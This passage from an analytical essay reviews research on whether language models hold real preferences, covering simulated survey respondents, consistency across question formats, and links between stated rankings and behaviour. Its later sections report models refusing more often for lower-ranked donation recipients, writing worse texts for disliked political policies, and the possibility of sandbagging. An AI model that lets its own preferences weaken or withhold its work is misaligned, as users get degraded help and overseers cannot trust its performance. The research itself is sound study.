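When a study needs a full ranking from each simulated person, the equivalent failure is preference degeneracy, where a model returns nearly the same ranking for very different profiles. This would be especially damaging in research on agreement. For example, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to select a statement that a divided population can accept, and it uses ChatGPT to generate both the statements and the preferences of different personas.

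Their criterion gives a minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t + ε of the possible statements to it. When ε is zero, for example, a group of 30% must prefer more than 70% of the possible statements. A statement's critical ε is the lowest ε at which no group can block it, and a value near zero indicates common ground.

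If all personas share one ranking, the whole population acts as a single group, and a statement's critical ε equals the share of statements ranked above it. Any reasonable voting rule then picks the unanimous favourite, so researchers can't use the data to compare voting rules. If the model instead copies the order in which it receives the statements, and the researcher shuffles that order for each persona, the rankings are unrelated. Large groups with shared dislikes then hardly ever form, so almost every statement has a critical ε near zero. The first dataset would suggest perfect consensus and the second that nearly anything is common ground, though the preferences don't depend on the persona in either dataset.

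Two correlations distinguish these cases, provided each persona receives the statements in its own random order.

| How the model ranks | Correlation with the order shown | Correlation between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the order shown | 1 | About 0 |
| Gives everyone the same ranking | About 0 | 1 |
| Ranks at random | About 0 | About 0 |
| Follows the persona | About 0 | High for similar personas, lower for others |

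If all personas see the same order, the first two rows look alike, because a copied ranking is then also a shared one.

To obtain preferences without a full ranking, Chooi and colleagues consider asking which of two statements a voter prefers, or asking for the least favourite in a set. A model that always picks the first statement listed will approve of it when asked for a preference and reject it when asked for the least favourite, so using both formats on the same statements would expose the habit. The paper's results are some evidence against complete degeneracy, because common voting rules sometimes chose statements with a large critical ε when the proposed method did not. This couldn't happen if all the personas had the same ranking.

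### Which causes the studies can test

Training on human preferences is a plausible cause, given the earlier evidence that it makes outputs less diverse. Suchecki and Florès also cite a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which base models matched the distribution of answers in an American opinion panel more closely than further-trained models did. Neither the European study nor the Lithuanian one compares the same model before and after training, which would be needed to test this. A wider spread in base models could also be misleading, since their answers to the census questions were spread almost evenly across the options. The simulated Europeans were more politically engaged and more worried about the climate than real ones, which fits a model trained to give agreeable answers but doesn't prove that training was the reason.

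The evidence for stereotyped use of personas is stronger, because Suchecki and Florès tested it by intervention. The models' answers depended heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's answers, where country was the best predictor. The researchers then removed the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 profiles and asked GPT-5-mini again.

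| GPT-5-mini's variance | Full profile | Three attributes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the attributes shown | 0.427 | 0.230 |
| Not predictable | 0.186 | 0.198 |
| Total | 0.613 | 0.428 |

GPT-5-mini's answers moved towards a default when it had less information about a person. Deleting attributes from the descriptions lowered the total and barely changed the unpredictable part. A shorter description fits a more varied group of people, so if the model's answers reflected this, the total would have stayed at about 0.61 and the unpredictable part would have doubled to about 0.38. The most common answer to each question also rose from 45% to 55% of answers on average. Marking the attributes "not recorded" instead of deleting them had nearly the same effect, so the shorter prompt was not the cause.

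The temperature setting explains part of the result for Gemini but can't be the main explanation for GPT-5-mini, which ran at temperature 1. Differences between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers to the same profile had a variance of 0.098, only 12% of the human variance that the profile leaves unexplained.

### Whether added variation restores human structure

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to vary its answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested this on six models by adding an instruction to answer like a real, varied respondent. The standard deviation across a respondent's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closing about half the gap to the human value of 1.19. The models used more of the scale, but their pattern of answers did not become more human. Their correlations became slightly less similar to those in human data, with the similarity falling from 0.682 to 0.663, and their tendency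 to agree grew slightly. Showing the models three real respondents' answers as examples changed almost nothing.

Adding random noise has the same limitation, and a rough calculation from GPT-5-mini's averages shows how large it is. Suppose a researcher shrinks the differences between the model's answers until the persona explains 0.192 of the human variance, then adds independent noise until the total is 1. Both kinds of spread now match people's, but the typical correlation between questions falls to about 0.09, less than half the human value, and the participation ratio rises to about 13, well above the human 9.67. The correlation with the matched person also falls from 0.26 to 0.13, below the 0.19 that a perfect sample would reach. If the researcher skips the shrinking and only adds the missing noise, the participation ratio is about 8.9, which is close to the human value only by coincidence,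 since the noise contains no information about anyone.

Adding independent noise to each answer isn't enough, because the differences among people who share a profile are correlated across questions. Someone who is unusually trusting for their age, country and values probably also expects others to be fair. To check whether a remedy restores these correlations, a researcher can subtract the answer expected from the profile, correlate what remains across questions, and compare the results with those from human respondents. Independent noise gives correlations near zero. The researcher can also question the same simulated respondents again, since a person's unusual views should mostly persist while noise changes each time.

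Longer descriptions have not solved the problem so far. In a separate 2026 analysis of simulated versions of individual people, Florès, who founded a company that sells synthetic samples, found an accuracy of 0.765 when the prompt contained only demographics and 0.757 when it also contained 500 of the person's own earlier answers. A larger project by Peng and colleagues (2026) found corresponding accuracies of 0.746 and 0.748. The kind of information may matter more than the amount, since an earlier study found that models given two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than models given only demographics.

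Combining models can make the problem worse. Averaging the answers of all the models in the Lithuanian study produced a lower similarity score than any single model, because averaging removes differences between respondents. Leng and colleagues (2026) instead weight outputs from different models, personas and prompts to match a human benchmark. A weighted total can't go beyond the outputs it combines, so if no version of the prompt produces more than 1% of respondents with no interest in politics, no set of weights will produce the 20% found among people.

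Suchecki and Florès suggest that future systems should estimate the expected answer for a profile, then add deviations that match the size, correlations and stability of real ones. In the Lithuanian study, researchers tried a statistical version of this idea by predicting each answer from the employee's profile and adding correlated deviations learned from other employees. This method scored 0.929, compared with 0.814 for the best language model. But it requires human answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a survey that nobody has run yet.

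## Agreement across question formats and with behaviour

The checks so far mostly change the order, labels or wording of a single kind of question. A researcher can also ask about the same options in different formats, for example by having the model compare them in pairs, put a price on each, and recommend one to a user. A preference should affect all three kinds of answer, while a habit of answering "A" affects only the pairwise comparisons, because the other two formats have no lettered options.

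### Why unlike formats make a stronger test

Suppose an option's score in one format is the sum of the model's preference, an artefact of the format, and chance, with variances of 2, 6 and 2. Two runs of the same format share both the preference and the artefact, so their scores correlate at (2 + 6) / 10, or 0.8. If the second run uses a format with unrelated artefacts, the runs share only the preference, and the correlation falls to 0.2. Answers can therefore be very repeatable even when the preference is weak, if the artefact is strong. Psychologists call agreement between unlike methods convergent validity.

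This reasoning fails when the formats share an artefact. If 5 of the 6 units of artefact variance came from something that affects both formats in the same way, the correlation between formats would be 0.7. A stock opinion learned in training could have this effect. A model trained on a lot of praise for education might rank it first among causes, price it highest and recommend it in free text, even for a town with excellent schools and unsafe water. Changing the scenario will expose such an opinion, which produces the same answer across formats.

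If a model rates every item 3 out of 5 and answers "equal preference" for every pair, its answers in the two formats also never conflict, but the correlation between them is undefined because neither varies.

Two results from earlier sections compare formats. Tasks kept the same sign in free-form and structured answers, and models' stated values matched their choices in dilemmas better when the models could state those values neutrally.

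### Comparing offers and pricing them

Some software uses a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for an item, then acts on the estimate. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with each other. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other listed two items with prices and asked how much the second item's price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two. A positive answer means that the person prefers the second item at the listed prices.

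If both kinds of answer reflect the same dollar values, an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose flight x costs $300 and flight y costs $400, and the model says the person would pay up to $350 for x and $500 for y. Then x is worth $50 more than its price and y is worth $100 more, so the model should answer the comparison with +$50 in favour of y.

The researchers asked each question 15 times in separate conversations and compared the averages. They counted two estimates as disagreeing if the 95% confidence interval for their difference excluded zero. In the example, an average of +$90 could count as a disagreement even though it still favours y. They counted a reversal only if the two estimates favoured different offers and each differed significantly from zero.

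They also tested whether answers within the comparison format add up. The answer for x against z should equal the answer for x against y plus the answer for y against z.

| Model | Comparison against its steps: disagree / reverse | Comparison against separate values: disagree / reverse | Average misfit for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% / 4.2% | 85.4% / 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% / 1.0% | 77.1% / 8.3% | 18.9% |
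| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% / 0% | 83.3% / 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% / 0% | 64.6% / 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% / 2.1% | 87.5% / 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% / 0% | 41.7% / 2.1% | 44.9% |

The last column gives the error, as a share of the listed prices, that remains after fitting the best dollar value to every item. For flights and apartments, this error was between 1.6% and 6.1%.

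All six models were inconsistent more often across formats than within one. The test across formats is harder to pass. For example, a model that answered "$0" to every comparison would pass the test within that format, because 0 = 0 + 0. But if it also valued every flight at $300, those values would imply that the person prefers the cheaper flight, which contradicts the $0 answers.

Qwen looks the most consistent in the middle columns, but it has the worst misfit for hotels. Its 6.2% is close to the 5% that chance would produce in a perfectly consistent model. Qwen probably looks this consistent because its answers varied more from call to call, which widens the confidence intervals and hides disagreements. If a model instead repeats one figure in all 15 calls to each question, its interval shrinks to a point and a difference of one dollar counts as a disagreement.

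Most of the disagreements are in size, not direction. GPT-5.5's two estimates differed in 40 of 48 cases but supported opposite choices in only one. Results that depend only on the ranking of options could still hold despite these differences, but exchange rates reported in dollars probably would not. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they note that people's stated prices also change with how the question is framed.

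### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher

People can also choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40. Many chose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

A recent experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 found the same pattern. The models saw 28 such pairs. In separate conversations, they chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and v the probability that the safer gamble got the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

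c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%.

With the lowest reasoning settings, the average rate was 48.4%. A model with no preferences could produce almost the same rate. If it always chose the first gamble in a study that balanced the order, and priced every gamble at $10, c and v would both be 0.5 and the rate would be 50%. But the experimenter also calculated |c − v|, the smallest inconsistency compatible with the two shares. For this model it would be zero, or about 0.12 if the model instead made each of ten choices at random, compared with an observed average of 0.34.

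The inconsistencies also ran mostly in one direction, which rules out pure chance. In 38.9% of cases the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, and in 9.5% they did the reverse. At the highest reasoning settings, these figures fell to 25.4% and 5.3%. When one gamble was plainly better, choices and prices rarely conflicted.

The experimenter suggests that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning and pricing draws attention to the payoff. This is a standard explanation for the human results. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples. In either case, disagreement between formats is weaker evidence against real preferences than agreement is for them, because an artefact is unlikely to produce agreement, while people with real preferences routinely give conflicting answers when the format changes.

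The same caution applies when comparing questionnaires with games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models put on a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, first from standard one-shot questions and then from strategic games. Models put more weight on the partner and the environment in the questions than in the games. Every model put a high weight on the environment when answering the questions, as we would expect if they were repeating a stock opinion. But choices in games also depend on what a model expects the other player to do, so a lower weight there doesn't prove that the stated concern was empty.

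### From rankings to advice, refusals and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared preferences with behaviour in five unnamed frontier models. The models compared all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, and the researchers turned the results into chess-style ratings. Separately, the models ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

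Comparing the paired choices with direct rankings guards against position bias in the paired design. Each pair appeared five times, three times in one order and twice in the other, so a model that always chose the first recipient would give 60% of the wins to whichever was listed first three times. If the original order followed a fixed list, position alone would produce a perfect ranking, as it did for the numbered charities. The researchers shuffled the list for each direct ranking, so this artefact could not reappear there. Two unrelated rankings of 36 items would typically have a correlation within about 0.17 of zero. When asked to sort the recipients alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, and the resulting order was unrelated to their preferences.

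A shared opinion could still explain the agreement between the two formats. The researchers asked which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world" in the paired comparisons, and which was best for the world overall in the direct ranking. A model could answer both questions from what it has read about each recipient's reputation.

The advice test is open to the same objection. A simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to donate to, and the resulting ratings correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The rankings therefore carry over to advice a user might act on. However, the agreement provides little evidence about motives, because "Which has the most positive impact?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question.

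Refusals are a less similar measure. For the rankings and advice, the researchers had replies open with a statement of compliance. When they removed this opening from the donation question, models often declined to choose. The researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer, and all five models needed more attempts for recipients they had ranked lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). One model cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals, whatever the recipient's rank, but how often it refused still depended on the recipient. A habit of picking a letter or position can't explain the link between refusals and rank. Controversy might, because a controversial recipient could get both a low ranking and more refusals without one causing the other.

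In the performance test, the user needed a correct answer to a yes/no reading question to win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64), one showed a weak opposite trend, and two showed no significant relationship. Even the correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a rise in accuracy of only 0.6 percentage points, from 88.9% to 89.5%, which was detectable because accuracy was averaged over 9,427 questions per recipient. The researchers found no significant differences on longer tasks involving web research or computer security, but they compared only ten recipients per model and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

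Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user needs good work, or the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to affect the work.

### Outcomes offered as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested effort more directly. After fitting each model's utilities, they had the seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the models that if their text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

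| Comparison | How often the first text won, excluding ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The last three rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. The harmful outcomes, such as funding for ethnically targeted bioweapons, appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones, so the models did not ignore the sponsor. A ceiling can't explain the first row either, because preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt, and the effort instruction easily beat that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference,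 and larger gaps in utility did not help.

The design still leaves some room for doubt. The sample prompt in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the work, tells the model not to mention the sponsor and to "focus solely on the essay topic", which a model could take as an instruction to disregard the pandas. One reader also objected that models can probably tell the competition is fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes had an effect in equally artificial prompts, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because training against harmful requests may affect a model's behaviour even when it doubts the story.

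The same account reports one exception, for political policies. At the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won more often, apparently because models wrote worse texts for the policies they ranked lowest. Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that dislike may affect a model's work in cases where liking doesn't.

Persistence may also be a more sensitive measure than quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in an agentic task leading to a donation, depending on who would receive the money. This suggests that models' values can sometimes affect how hard they work.

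### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required each of 20 models to pick one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then do it. In one experiment, the two tasks differed only in length, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious (sorting, converting temperatures) and others were creative (inventing metaphors, writing crossword clues). The experiment measured how much more often a model chose the shorter version for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with a similar length of output.

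A constant answer scores zero on this measure. Always picking "A" selects the shorter list 50% of the time for both kinds of task, because the researchers randomised the order, and always picking the shorter list gives 100% for both. The gap was usually positive, and it grew with capability among the nine models that always reason (correlation 0.83). The researchers call this an aversion to tedium. Another possible explanation is that the models are avoiding mistakes, since a long list of conversions offers more chances for error than a long list of metaphors.

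The models also chose between questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers derived 20 from essays that models had written when free to write about anything. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all other categories. Position bias can't explain this match between the free essays and the forced choices, because the essay task had no options to choose from. A habit of producing contemplative text could explain it, since 336 of the 400 free essays had a contemplative tone and a model with that habit may favour questions that invite such text.

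Position effects were often very large and did not carry over between experiments. According to the fitted values, Mistral Large would choose the second of two equally attractive questions about 80% of the time, but the first of two equally attractive work tasks about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated these effects and removed them from the preference scores, but not from their count of circular preferences, which fell as models became more capable. When they excluded models with strong position effects, this trend was somewhat weaker but remained for the questions, and was no longer significant for the work tasks.

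These choices are closer to behaviour than a choice between two imaginary outcomes, but the model is still answering a question with "A" or "B". The study did not measure whether models worked better on the tasks they preferred.

### Why a null effect on effort does not show an artefact

The table shows why a model's preferences didn't necessarily come from the question format, even though the outcomes it preferred didn't improve its work.

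| Finding | Artefact of one format | Preference that doesn't affect effort | Preference that affects effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predict other choices in the same format | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| The ranking reappears in an unlike format | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Work improves for preferred outcomes | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

A null result on effort counts against the last column, but it can't distinguish between the first two. The second row can, and its evidence favours a preference, because the rankings in the Institute's study matched across formats and predicted refusals. Zhou and Ackerman used only one format, but always choosing the same letter can't explain their utilities, which rose with the number of lives saved.

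People's preferences don't always affect their effort, too. A doctor may like some patients much more than others but treat them all equally well because she was trained to. We wouldn't conclude from this that she had misreported whom she liked. Similarly, a model trained to do good work for every user could report its preferences accurately and still work equally hard for everyone.

### A thin preference or a habit of reporting

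If a model's answers are stable across formats but don't affect its effort, it is unclear whether to call them preferences. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, so consistent choices are enough, even if the model has no feelings or goals. This definition is useful in practice because the model's choices are what matter when a user asks where to donate or a company lets a model allocate a budget. In both cases, the model's ranking will affect who gets the money.

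*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues instead that a ranking that never motivates work isn't a desire, because people show that they value something by working for it. It argues that we should assume models have no desires until someone finds evidence of them. On this account, a model that ranks pandas above cockroaches is reporting a judgement, much as it would report that one city is larger than another. The report can be stable because the judgement is common in the training text.

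A reader of that post pointed to a study in which models' reports of how much they wanted to do a task matched their choices. The reply was that liking a task may just be predicting that one will do it well, whereas the incentive experiment kept the task fixed and varied only the outcome. The distinction is fair, but it limits the conclusion to preferences over outcomes, so the conclusion doesn't apply to the choices in *AI Revealed Preferences*, which concern tasks.

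The thin reading is better supported for advice and choices, because the rankings predict both. It does not justify inferring that a model will secretly work harder for one cause or sabotage another. Slama and colleagues stress that they did not measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Further tests could narrow the disagreement. A researcher could ask the model which option most people would choose and compare the answer with the model's own ranking. If the two were identical, the model might only be repeating common opinion, while a stable difference would be harder to explain that way. The researcher could also give the model an unrelated task that requires it to pick a recipient or a supplier, without asking for its view. If the ranking still predicted the pick, a habit of answering questions about preferences would no longer be enough to explain the results.
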